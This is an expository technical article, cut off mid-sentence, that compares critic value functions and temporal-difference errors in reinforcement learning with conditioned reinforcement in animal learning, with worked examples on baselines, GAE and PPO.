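# Learned Value Functions as Conditioned Reinforcers in Deep Reinforcement Learning

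## Reinforcers, rewards and learned values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Like the psychology of animal learning, it has to deal with the fact that an action may lead to a reward only much later, after many other actions. A chess program that wins a game has made dozens of moves but receives only one reward, at the end. Some of those moves helped it win and others nearly lost the game, but the program can't tell which from the result alone. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem.

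Animals and programs can both cope with delayed reward by learning to predict it, because the prediction is available before the reward is. In psychology, a conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens behaviour because it predicts reward. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. In actor-critic methods, one component, the critic, learns the values and uses them to train another, the actor, which chooses the actions. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the critic's estimates as conditioned reinforcement for the actor. Testing that comparison requires exact definitions from both fields.

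### Primary and conditioned reinforcement

A primary reinforcer is an outcome that strengthens behaviour without prior learning. Food does this for a hungry rat because the effect is a product of evolution. A conditioned reinforcer, or secondary reinforcer, strengthens behaviour because it has come to predict reward. *Conditioned Reinforcement* (Bell and McDevitt, 2014) gives the traditional criterion that a stimulus is a conditioned reinforcer if presenting it immediately after a response makes that response more likely in future.

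The psychologist B. F. Skinner demonstrated conditioned reinforcement in the 1930s. He put hungry rats in a box with a food dispenser that clicked each time it released a pellet, and for four of them he paired the click with food sixty times. Until then, pressing the lever in the box had no effect. Skinner then emptied the dispenser and connected it to the lever, so that a press produced only the click. The rats pressed the lever many times, although pressing had never brought them food. They never reached the top rate of rats that had earned food by pressing, and the behaviour gradually died out, which psychologists call extinction.

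Because the response was new, only the click could have taught it in Skinner's design. If the rats had first learned to press for food and then kept pressing for the click, the pressing could have been an old habit. Later experimenters added a second lever that produces a neutral signal, to rule out the possibility that the animals are merely restless or will press for any change in their surroundings. Rats press more on the lever that produces the food-related signal, but they show no such preference if the signal and the food did not occur together during earlier training.

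Some researchers doubt that such a stimulus acquires value of its own. Bell and McDevitt describe three alternative or supplementary accounts. Roughly, the click might make the press stand out in memory (marking), fill the gap between press and food (bridging), or signal how soon the food will come (timing). All three emphasise the information in the stimulus. Researchers have to infer from a rat's behaviour which account is right, but they can inspect an algorithm's update rule to see how a learned prediction affects behaviour. This is one reason to compare the two.

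### Hull's two answers to delay

By the early 1940s, experiments on delayed reward appeared to contradict one another. In one, animals learned to dig through sawdust for food equally well whether they ate at once or thirty seconds later. In another, a five-minute delay did not impair maze learning, but in two others, a one-minute delay made a maze much harder to learn. Perin reviewed the procedures in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* (1943) and found that the animals unaffected by delay had entered the feeding compartment straight away and waited there, with a perforated lid over the dish, while the others had waited outside. He concluded that the compartment and the presence of the food had acted as secondary reinforcers, so reinforcement for the animals inside was in effect immediate.

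Perin also ran five groups of animals with delays of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds between response and reward. Even the animals with a two-second delay sped up more slowly than those with no delay, and after fifty trials they still took longer to respond.

Perin's adviser was Clark Hull, one of the most prominent learning theorists of the period, whose theory had two mechanisms for learning across a delay. In one of them, Hull supposed that an action leaves an internal stimulus, or trace, that fades with time, and that reward strengthens whatever is still active when it arrives. Sutton and Barto report that in the 1932 and 1943 versions the trace decays exponentially and is effectively gone after 30 to 40 seconds. In Hull's later *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), the trace of a brief stimulus rises for about 0.45 seconds and then falls as a power function of time. With either curve,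 learning from a trace requires no knowledge of the route to the goal. However, reward can strengthen only actions whose traces remain, and it favours recent actions whether or not they helped.

Hull's other mechanism was conditioned reinforcement passing backwards from the goal. When a rat runs a maze every day, food strengthens the last turn, and the corridor just before the food becomes a conditioned reinforcer because the rat always sees it shortly before eating. On later runs, entering that corridor strengthens the turn that led into it. The stretch before that then comes to predict the corridor, and so on towards the start. The process can continue past the first step because Hull's 1949 statement includes secondary reinforcers: a neutral stimulus gains reinforcing power from regular closeness to a reinforcing state of affairs, "whether primary or secondary".

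In Hull's theory, the trace produces a short gradient, in which learning weakens as the delay grows, and conditioned reinforcement extends that gradient to longer delays. This extension depends on stimuli occurring during the delay. Sutton and Barto point out that delay impairs learning less when such stimuli occur regularly, which fits Perin's interpretation of the covered food dish.

Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate to a metronome that predicted food. After a black square had preceded the metronome ten times, with no food, the dog began to salivate to the square too. Longer chains of this kind are known to be hard to produce, partly because the metronome loses its effect when food stops following it. A maze avoids this problem as long as food is waiting at the end, because every completed run pairs the last link in the chain with food again.

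### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning formalizes the same situation. At each time step t, the learner, or agent, is in a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. It then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The reward is a number set by the task's designer, and it takes the place of the primary reinforcer. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want. For example, they should reward a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

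Their book has a maze small enough to work through by hand. A rat starts at a fork. Turning left brings it to a second fork, with an empty box on the left and a reward of 4 on the right. Turning right at the start brings it to a third fork, with a reward of 2 on the left and 3 on the right. The three forks are the states, "left" and "right" are the actions, and the first turn brings no reward by itself.

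A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). A rat that knows nothing might toss a coin at every fork, so that π(left|s) = π(right|s) = 0.5. The return is the total of the rewards that follow a given moment, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Niv (2009) explains in *Reinforcement learning in the brain* that theorists first introduced the discount to keep the sum finite when a task has no end. Discounting also fits the preference of people and animals for earlier rewards, and it has the same effect as a constant chance of the task ending at each step.

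Hull's system contains a partly similar term, a multiplier on the strength of a response that shrinks as the reward gets later. Hull's multiplier describes how delay affects an animal's learning, whereas the discount factor is part of the task's definition and sets how much a late reward is worth. A task with γ = 1, which does not discount late rewards, can still be very hard to learn.

The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it goes on following its present policy:

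V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. With γ = 0.9 the maze gives these values:

| State | Coin toss at every fork | Left at the first fork, right at the next |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | 2.025 | 3.6 |
| Left-hand fork | 2 | 4 |
| Right-hand fork | 2.5 | 3 |

The largest reward, 4, lies beyond the left-hand fork, but the right-hand fork correctly has the higher value for a rat that turns at random, because that rat will miss the 4 half the time. Once the rat has learned to turn right at the second fork, the left-hand fork has the higher value. A state's value always depends on the policy, so a signal based on value can push an early learner towards a place that a better learner would skip.

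There are two ways to find these numbers without knowing the layout. The agent can run the maze many times and average the returns that followed each fork. Or it can use the fact that the return at one step contains the return at the next, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, from which it follows that

V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

For the coin-tossing rat at the first fork, the immediate reward is 0 and the next value is 2 or 2.5 with equal chance, so V = 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025. The value of the start comes entirely from the values of the places after it, much as reinforcing power passes back along the maze from the food in Hull's account. While the estimates are wrong, the two sides of the equation differ. The difference observed on a single step is the temporal-difference error, which many actor-critic methods use to train the actor.

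### A language model as a policy

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. It takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The text so far, including the user's request, is the state. The next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are its policy. The new state is the old text plus the chosen token. When the answer is complete, a checking program or another model scores it. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the single score at the end is an outcome reward.

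Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting. The return from every point in the text is then the final score, so the value of an unfinished text is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues as usual. If the model solves the problem in three attempts out of ten, the value at the start is 0.3. A line that resolves the main difficulty might raise it to 0.8, and a dropped minus sign might cut it to 0.05. These changes come hundreds or thousands of tokens before the score and show which steps mattered. The score alone applies equally to the good line and the filler around it.

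Learning such values is much harder for text than for a maze, because a rat returns to the same fork every day and can average over its visits, while a long unfinished text hardly ever occurs twice. A critic for a language model therefore has to be a function with adjustable parameters that can estimate the value of texts it wasn't trained on. Sutton and Barto describe this as the usual approach when there are too many states to keep a separate average for each, and they warn that its accuracy depends a good deal on the form of the function.

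In training, a learned value might reinforce behaviour in its own right, as the click did for Skinner's rats, or it might only make learning from the final score less noisy. Which role it plays bears on what happens when training keeps no learned value. Methods such as group-relative policy optimization have no critic and instead compare several attempts at the same problem. The model might still contain information about value in some other form, or it might lack that information, which would affect how well it gives credit to single steps.

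Dropping the critic might also affect what a model comes to pursue. An acquired drive is a learned disposition to seek something that was at first only a means to reward, as when a person goes on amassing money with no thought of spending it. An agent that picks its actions by comparing learned values will head for states with high values, and Sutton and Barto call this its "more proximal motive". An agent with no learned values might still have such motives, since a policy trained on the final score alone could contain a settled tendency to seek the means. Hull already distinguished reinforcement from drive, with one corollary for stimuli that come to reinforce behaviour and another for stimuli that come to arouse a drive.

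## How the temporal-difference error acts as a conditioned reinforcer

Every step that an agent takes lets its critic check an estimate. Before the step, the critic's estimate of the return is V(s). After it, the agent has a reward r and stands in a new state s′, so the critic can make a better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′). The temporal-difference (TD) error is the later estimate minus the earlier one:

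δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is positive when a step goes better than the critic predicted and negative when it goes worse. For the coin-tossing rat in the maze, the first fork has a value of 2.025. Turning right gives an error of 0.9 × 2.5 − 2.025 = 0.225, and turning left gives 0.9 × 2 − 2.025 = −0.225. The errors favour turning right even though neither turn brings any reward.

The same error drives two updates, one to the critic and one to the actor:

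V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + βδ

Here α and β are small positive learning rates, and H(s, a) is the actor's preference for action a in state s. The higher the preference, the more often the actor chooses that action. The critic updates the value of the state the agent has just left, whichever action the agent took there, while the actor updates only the preference for that action. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, points out that the two rules are otherwise almost identical. When the error is zero, neither the value nor the preference changes.

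Barto argues that one guess can be used to correct an earlier one because the later guess includes r, which is real information, and so tends to be more accurate. He compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and notes that the estimates converge on the correct values under fairly general conditions. The method also saves memory, because the critic has to store only the latest prediction, while a conventional predictor that looks ten steps ahead has to store ten past predictions, and the inputs behind them, until the outcomes arrive.

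### A chain of three states

Suppose an agent passes through states S1, S2 and S3 before reaching the end. It takes the same forward action in each state, and only the last step gives a reward, which is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the critic's learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The critic updates each state's value as soon as the agent leaves that state.

| Run | Error leaving S1 | Error leaving S2 | Error leaving S3 | V(S1) afterwards | V(S2) afterwards | V(S3) afterwards |
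|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.063 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, the reward is entirely unpredicted, so the error is 1. This error strengthens the last action and raises the value of S3 to 0.5. In the second run, the step from S2 into S3 produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although no reward has arrived yet. That error strengthens the second action and raises the value of S2 above zero.

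On the third run, the step from S1 to S2 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, which raises the actor's preference for the first action even though the reward is still two steps away. If the actor learned from each step's immediate reward alone, only its preference for the last action would ever rise.

Meanwhile, the error at the reward itself shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, because the critic predicts the reward more accurately. The values converge to 0.81, 0.9 and 1, where every error is zero. The actor then stops learning but keeps the preferences it has built up.

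The learned values can still reinforce a new action. Suppose the agent finds an action that leads to S2 from another state whose value is 0. The error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the actor strengthens the new action at once, before the agent goes on from S2 to the reward. Skinner tested the click in the same way. The error shrinks with repetition, however, because the critic also raises the value of the new starting state. That value rises to 0.405, so the same step produces an error of only 0.405 on the next visit.

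### Why a rise in value counts as reward

When the agent left S2 in the third run, the error was 0.45 and the reward was zero. If the critic had predicted zero and the agent had received a reward of 0.45 there, the error would have been the same, and so would the changes to the critic and the actor. Sutton and Barto write that the difference γV(s′) − V(s) has "the same status" in the error as the reward, so a rise in predicted value has the same effect on learning as an equal reward. They count this among the main reasons for developing the algorithm.

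Sutton and Barto therefore treat the critic's error as a conditioned reinforcement signal for the actor, because it evaluates each action immediately, even when the reward comes much later. Conditioned reinforcement had the same function in Hull's theory, where it passed backwards from the goal. Sutton and Barto extend the point to methods such as Q-learning, which has no separate actor and learns a value for each action in each state.

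Barto calls the whole TD error the effective reinforcement and splits it into the primary reinforcement, r, and the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s), which he identifies with secondary reinforcement. In the chain, the error of 1 at the end of the first run is entirely primary, and the error of 0.2025 at the start of the third is entirely secondary. The error at the last step of the third run combines a reward of 1 with a change in value of −0.75. Strictly, then, only the change in value is conditioned reinforcement, not the whole TD error.

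With such a signal, the actor can learn from immediate consequences alone. Barto borrows a distinction from Paul Werbos, another pioneer of these methods, between a tactical objective, which covers only immediate consequences, and a strategic one, which includes distant consequences. The actor's objective is tactical, since it learns to maximize only the effective reinforcement on the next step. This also serves the strategic objective because the effective reinforcement already includes the critic's predictions of the future.

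The critic creates no extra reward by doing this. Discounted back to the start, the errors in the third run total 0.2025 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.81, the same as in the first run, where the total was 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. In general, the discounted errors of a run add up to the return minus the value the critic had given the starting state. Learning shifts this total to earlier steps, and it falls to zero once the critic predicts the return correctly.

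Reward and a rise in value are also equivalent only within a single update. Over many runs, the environment keeps supplying the reward however well the critic predicts it, but a predicted value decays if reward never follows.

### Second-order conditioning

Sutton and Barto show that a cue can both gain and lose borrowed value in a simulation of classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied. Their TD model is in effect a critic without an actor. The cue's "associative strength" takes the place of its value, and the food or other significant event replaces the reward.

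The simulation repeats Pavlov's procedure with the metronome and the black square. Cue B, like the metronome, already predicts food and has a strength of about 1.6. The program then repeatedly presents cue A just before B, without food. Cue A gains strength although food has never followed it. With more training, A's strength peaks and then declines, because B loses its own strength and can no longer support A. Sutton and Barto report the same rise and fall in animal experiments, and add that experimenters can sustain the effect by occasionally pairing B with food again.

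A simple calculation shows where the peak comes from. Each cue is one state, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the value of B starts at 1.65. Each time the agent leaves B without food, the value of B falls by a tenth. Each time it passes from A to B, the value of A moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × V(B). After nine pairings, the value of A has risen to 0.575 and the value of B has fallen to 0.639. The error at A is now zero, because 0.9 × 0.639 is also 0.575. After that, the target is below the value of A, so A's value falls too, reaching about 0.21 after thirty pairings.

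An influential older model, proposed by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, does not produce this effect. In their model, an animal learns on each trial in proportion to its prediction error, the difference between the event that occurs and the prediction from all the cues present. The model treats the whole trial as one moment, so if A and B occur without food, the only error is negative and A gains no value. The TD model adds the prediction at the next moment to the target, so the arrival of B can itself produce a positive error.

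That addition also led to a testable prediction. In blocking, a rabbit that has learned that a tone predicts a puff of air to its eye learns almost nothing about a light that comes on with the tone, because the puff is no longer a surprise. Under the TD model, if the light begins before the tone, the rabbit should learn about the light, and its association between the tone and the puff should weaken. Nobody had observed this when the model appeared. Sutton and Barto report that Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed the prediction in a 1987 experiment on rabbits.

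This is better evidence than a fit to results already known, but it concerns the critic's half of the theory. The rabbit closes its eyelid in anticipation of the puff, which the experimenter delivers whatever the rabbit does. These results support the idea that predictions train earlier predictions, but do not test whether a rise in prediction strengthens the action that came before it.

### From checkers to the actor-critic

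Programmers used the idea before they had a theory of it. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that scored board positions by a weighted sum of features and chose its moves by looking several moves ahead. The program adjusted the weights to make the score of the present position "look like" the score of the likely later positions found by the search. *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (Barto, 2019) identifies this as the key feature of TD learning, since it adjusts an estimate using a later estimate made by the same formula. The program could therefore learn at every move instead of once a game.

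Marvin Minsky made the connection to psychology two years later, in the same paper that named the credit-assignment problem. He took a simple machine that a trainer rewards for success and added a unit that learns, by Pavlovian conditioning, which environmental signals tend to come before reward. The unit then issues its own reinforcement signals whenever those environmental signals appear. If these reinforcement signals could condition further signals, Minsky reasoned, the machine might learn to work through chains of subproblems without the trainer's help.

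Minsky also saw that signals that reinforce one another form a positive feedback loop, which the designer has to stabilize, and that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served it. He wondered whether the same difficulty explained why chains of conditioned reinforcers are so hard to demonstrate in simpler animals.

The form of the TD error removes the simplest version of the feedback problem. If two states lead only to each other and neither gives a reward, a discount factor of 0.9 moves each value towards 0.9 times the other, so both shrink to zero whatever they start at. This holds for a table with a separate entry for each state, learned from the agent's own behaviour. Sutton and Barto give examples in which the estimates grow without limit when the critic is an approximate function and learns about one policy from the behaviour of another.

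In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined a separate actor and critic in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only training signal was a penalty when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, which could come many pushes after the mistake. The critic learned to predict failure from the position and motion of the cart and pole, so a push towards danger immediately produced a negative temporal-difference error. In psychological terms, this was conditioned punishment, the same mechanism as conditioned reinforcement with the sign reversed.

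The work grew out of a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons seek a local form of pleasure and avoid a local form of pain. Barto (2019) recalls that the researchers did not at first fully appreciate how closely Sutton's algorithm resembled Samuel's. By 1995 Barto was explaining the actor-critic to neuroscientists, who had found dopamine neurons whose activity was much like the critic's error. He warned them not to equate the actor with a whole animal. An animal probably contains many such learning systems, and the "actions" of some may be signals to other parts of the brain.

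### Storing value apart from responses

Psychologists had meanwhile lost interest in conditioned reinforcement. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, observe that the standard mathematical models of animal learning from the 1970s and 1980s left it out, and that mainly animal trainers and reinforcement-learning researchers kept using it. Their own model includes it, and they call the process chaining, after Skinner's term for linking single actions into sequences.

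The model has three quantities. Each state S has a primary reinforcement value u(S), which evolution has fixed, and a conditioned reinforcement value w(S), which the animal learns. Each behaviour B in each state has a response value v(S→B), which the animal also learns and which determines how often it chooses that behaviour. After the animal does B in state S and arrives in S′, both learned quantities change:

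Δv(S→B) = αᵥ [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The rule for w is the critic's update without discounting. The model instead gives neutral states a small negative u to represent the time and energy spent in them. Without w, the rule for v reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to actions, and the animal can learn only the last step of a sequence. Enquist and colleagues prove that when w is included and the learning rates are small enough, v and w come close to their true long-term values. Conditioned reinforcement thus approximates dynamic programming, a standard technique for calculating the best course of action, without the complete knowledge of the environment that dynamic programming requires.

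In one simulation, an animal can take a reward of 1 immediately, or wait and then take a reward of 5. At first it mostly takes the small reward. Occasionally it waits by chance and collects the large one, which gives conditioned value to the state that follows waiting. That state then reinforces waiting, and the animal gradually stops taking the small reward. Many researchers think associative learning cannot produce this kind of self-control.

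Because v and w have separate learning rates, α_w can be zero for a stimulus while α_v is not. An animal can then learn what to do when the stimulus appears, but will never act to produce it. Enquist and colleagues suggest that evolution may have set the rates differently for different stimuli, and so determined what can become a conditioned reinforcer in each species.

The model also shows a limit of conditioned reinforcement. Value cannot pass back along a sequence until the animal has reached the reward, which at first happens only by luck. If there are ten behaviours to choose from at each step and any mistake sends the animal back to the start, a four-step sequence takes about 10,000 attempts. Learning is much faster if the animal sometimes starts near the end, as when a squirrel finds a nut with a cracked shell. Animal trainers arrange this by teaching the last step first, so that each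 new step leads to a state that already has value. Learning time then grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

As evidence, Enquist and colleagues cite studies in which macaques and pigeons learned to press keys in a fixed order, and the number of attempts rose roughly linearly with the length of the sequence. The trainers began with the first step and at each stage rewarded the part learned so far. Almost any animal that learns one step at a time would show this linear increase under such training, so the result is compatible with chaining but is only weak evidence for it over other explanations. The paper's broader conclusion, that associative learning may suffice to explain optimal behaviour in most or all non-human animals, rests mainly on the mathematics and simulations.

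The actor's update subtracts the value of the state, while the rule for responses in Enquist and colleagues' chaining model subtracts the value of the particular response. Suppose that an agent has settled on one action that leads from S1 to S2, so that S1 is worth 0.81, and then tries another that leads to S2 just as quickly. In the actor-critic, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, so the new action gains nothing because it is no improvement. In the chaining model, the new response's value starts at zero, and reaching S2 raises it until it equals the old response's value. An experimenter could test for this difference by giving a trained rat a second lever that makes the same click as the first.

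### The cue's value and the change in value

In TD learning, no state is reinforcing by itself, because the effect of arriving in a state depends on where the agent was before. The traditional criterion for a conditioned reinforcer instead treats the power to reinforce as a property of the stimulus.

Once the chain is fully learned, S2 always has a value of 0.9, but the effect of reaching it depends on the value of the previous state. Arriving from a state of value 0 gives an error of 0.81 and strengthens the action. Arriving from S1, whose value already reflects S2, gives an error of 0 and changes nothing. Returning from S3, which has a value of 1, gives an error of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 and weakens the action.

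This is the main mismatch between the two theories, and the algorithm would work badly without subtracting the previous state's value. If the actor received the discounted value of each new state as a bonus, with nothing subtracted, it would receive 0.81 every time it entered S2, and it could collect more by repeatedly stepping back to S1 and re-entering S2 than by going on to the end. With the subtraction, stepping back gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and returning to S2 gives an error of zero. Sutton and Barto sometimes describe the critic's value estimates as the conditioned reinforcement, but in their most careful statements they attribute the actor's learning to changes in the critic's predictions.

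The mismatch matters more after long training than in Skinner's original experiment. His rats did not expect the click when they first pressed, so the rise in value was large and both theories predict that they would learn to press. The theories make different predictions once a rat expects the click whenever it approaches the lever. If the click reinforces by its own value, it should keep strengthening each press for as long as that value lasts. According to TD learning, the click stops reinforcing as soon as the rat fully expects it, and the rat keeps pressing only because the actor has kept its earlier preference. To find out how much a cue can reinforce, an experimenter would have to present it when the animal does not expect it.

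## When a critic reinforces behaviour and when it is only a baseline

The temporal-difference error includes the critic's value estimates for the state the agent has reached, V(s′), and the state it has left, V(s). V(s′) can reinforce the action that led to s′, as the click reinforced lever pressing in Skinner's rats. V(s) is a baseline. Subtracting it makes learning less noisy but favours no action on average. Some algorithms use the critic only as a baseline, so an agent with a critic may still learn only from reward.

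### Why the baseline makes no difference on average

The two jobs are easiest to separate in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise the expected return. After taking action a in state s, the agent makes the update

θ ← θ + α w ∇ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and α for the learning rate. Changing the parameters in the direction ∇ln π(a|s) makes action a more likely and the other actions less likely. The weight w sets the size of the change, and a negative weight reverses its direction. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the weight is the return G. With a baseline, it is G − b(s).

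The baseline's average contribution to the update is

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ln π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step works because π∇ln π equals ∇π and b(s), which does not depend on the action, can be moved outside the sum. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

At the left-hand fork in the rat's maze, for example, turning right gives a reward of 4, turning left gives none, and the rat chooses each with equal probability. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for each action. Ignoring the learning rate, a right turn then adds half the weight to the preference for "right", and a left turn subtracts half the weight from it.

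| Baseline | Change after turning right | Change after turning left | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (the true value) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −3 | 5 | 1 |

With the true value as the baseline, both turns produce the same update, so the noise disappears. A baseline of 10 makes single updates very inaccurate, but their average is still 1. Sutton and Barto point out that a good baseline has to vary with the state, since in some states all actions lead to high returns and in others all actions lead to low returns. This makes the value function a natural choice.

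A baseline can still affect which policy an agent ends up with, because the agent learns from single samples rather than the average. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used natural policy gradient to train agents to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared a higher and a lower baseline that produce equally noisy updates. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs found the best action, but with the lower one, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. When the baseline is too low, almost any result exceeds it, so the agent strengthens whatever it happens to do first. The value function did not cause this problem in their example, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that a value baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

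So a poor baseline can do lasting harm by amplifying the effects of chance early in training, but it does not consistently favour one action over another.

### When the next state's value is wrong

V(s′) is not a baseline, because it depends on the action. Suppose that the critic's estimate of each next state is the true value plus an error e(s′), and that action a leads to state s′ₐ. If the weight is the one-step TD error, the average update contains the extra term

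γ Σₐ e(s′ₐ) ∇π(a|s)

If the critic's error is the same after every action, it factors out of the sum as the baseline did, and the term is zero. Otherwise the term pushes the policy towards actions whose next states the critic overvalues. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) gives a general formula for the difference between the two updates and a method for reducing it.

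With a correct critic there is no such difference, and the TD error averages out to the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the policy would on average from that state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats bias of this kind as a worse problem than noise. More data averages out noise, but a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

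A single value can be both a reinforcer and a baseline within one run. In the chain of three states, V(S2) is a baseline for the action the agent takes in S2 and a consequence of the earlier action that led there. When the algorithm subtracts V(S2) on the next step, it can cancel the credit the earlier action received for leading to S2.

### Generalized advantage estimation

How much of this credit the algorithm takes back depends on how long it waits before relying on the critic. It can use the next state's value after one reward, or wait for two rewards or more:

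Â⁽¹⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ) = δₜ

Â⁽²⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²V(Sₜ₊₂) − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁

Â⁽³⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³V(Sₜ₊₃) − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂

Estimates of the advantage of the action at time t can be written as sums of TD errors because V(Sₜ₊₁) has a plus sign in δₜ and a minus sign in the next error, so it cancels. Waiting longer makes the estimate depend less on the critic but more on chance in later steps.

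Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. The weights are 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The error δₜ is in every estimate, so its total weight is 1. The next error is in all but the first, and their weights add up to λ. Continuing in this way gives

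Â = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Grouping the rewards and the values separately shows what the critic contributes:

| Part of the estimate | For any λ | At λ = 0 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Rₜ₊₁ + γλRₜ₊₂ + (γλ)²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Rₜ₊₁ | Gₜ |
| Later values | (1 − λ)[γV(Sₜ₊₁) + γ²λV(Sₜ₊₂) + …] | γV(Sₜ₊₁) | 0 |
| Baseline | −V(Sₜ) | −V(Sₜ) | −V(Sₜ) |

At λ = 1, the later values cancel completely, and the estimate is the return minus V(Sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors cannot bias the average update. At λ = 0, the estimate includes only the immediate reward, so all other reinforcement must come from the next state's value. When λ is between 0 and 1, the algorithm credits an action with the next state's value and takes back a fraction λ of that credit one step later.

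Suppose, as in Skinner's experiment, an agent has learned to assign value v to a click, and a lever press now produces the click but no food. If the value before the press is zero, the advantage of pressing is (1 − λ)γv. At λ = 0 the click reinforces the press with its full discounted value, and at λ = 0.95 with a twentieth of that. At λ = 1 the click does not reinforce the press at all, so the agent would never learn to press for it, however accurate its critic was.

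λ also connects the algorithm to Hull's other mechanism, the fading trace. Sutton and Barto describe an equivalent way of computing such updates, in which each action leaves an "eligibility trace" that shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, and each TD error strengthens actions in proportion to their remaining traces. They compare these to Hull's traces, and the combination of traces and learned values to his full theory. At λ = 0 the trace is gone after one step and conditioned reinforcement has to bridge any longer delay. At λ = 1 the trace fades only through discounting, and reward reaches every earlier action directly.

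### The storeroom

An agent is in a room with two doors. The critic values the room at 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. One door ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. The other leads to a storeroom, where the episode ends on the next step with no reward. The critic wrongly values the storeroom at 0.9.

For the door that ends the episode, the only TD error is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the advantage is 0 whatever λ is. Going into the storeroom produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. The next step produces an error of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, because the reward that the critic predicted does not come. The estimated advantage of the storeroom is therefore

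0.31 + 0.9λ × (−0.9) = 0.31 − 0.81λ

| λ | Credit from the storeroom's value | Baseline | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.608 | −0.5 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | −0.5 | −0.095 |
| 0.95 | 0.041 | −0.5 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign changes at λ = 0.31/0.81, or about 0.38. Below that, the agent learns to choose the storeroom, which gives no reward, over a door that gives a reward of 0.5. Above it, the agent learns to avoid the storeroom. The critic, the rewards and the agent's experience are the same in every row.

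At low λ, the mistake lasts only as long as the critic's error does. Suppose λ is 0, each visit lowers the storeroom's value by a tenth, and the first room's value stays at 0.5. The first five visits strengthen the choice of the storeroom. By the sixth, the storeroom's value has fallen to 0.53, and the TD error on entering it is slightly negative.

### Clipped policy updates

Many deep-learning agents combine GAE with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for limiting how far the policy moves in response to the advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it so that an agent could make several updates from the same batch of experience without changing its policy too much. For each action in the batch, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes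 the average of

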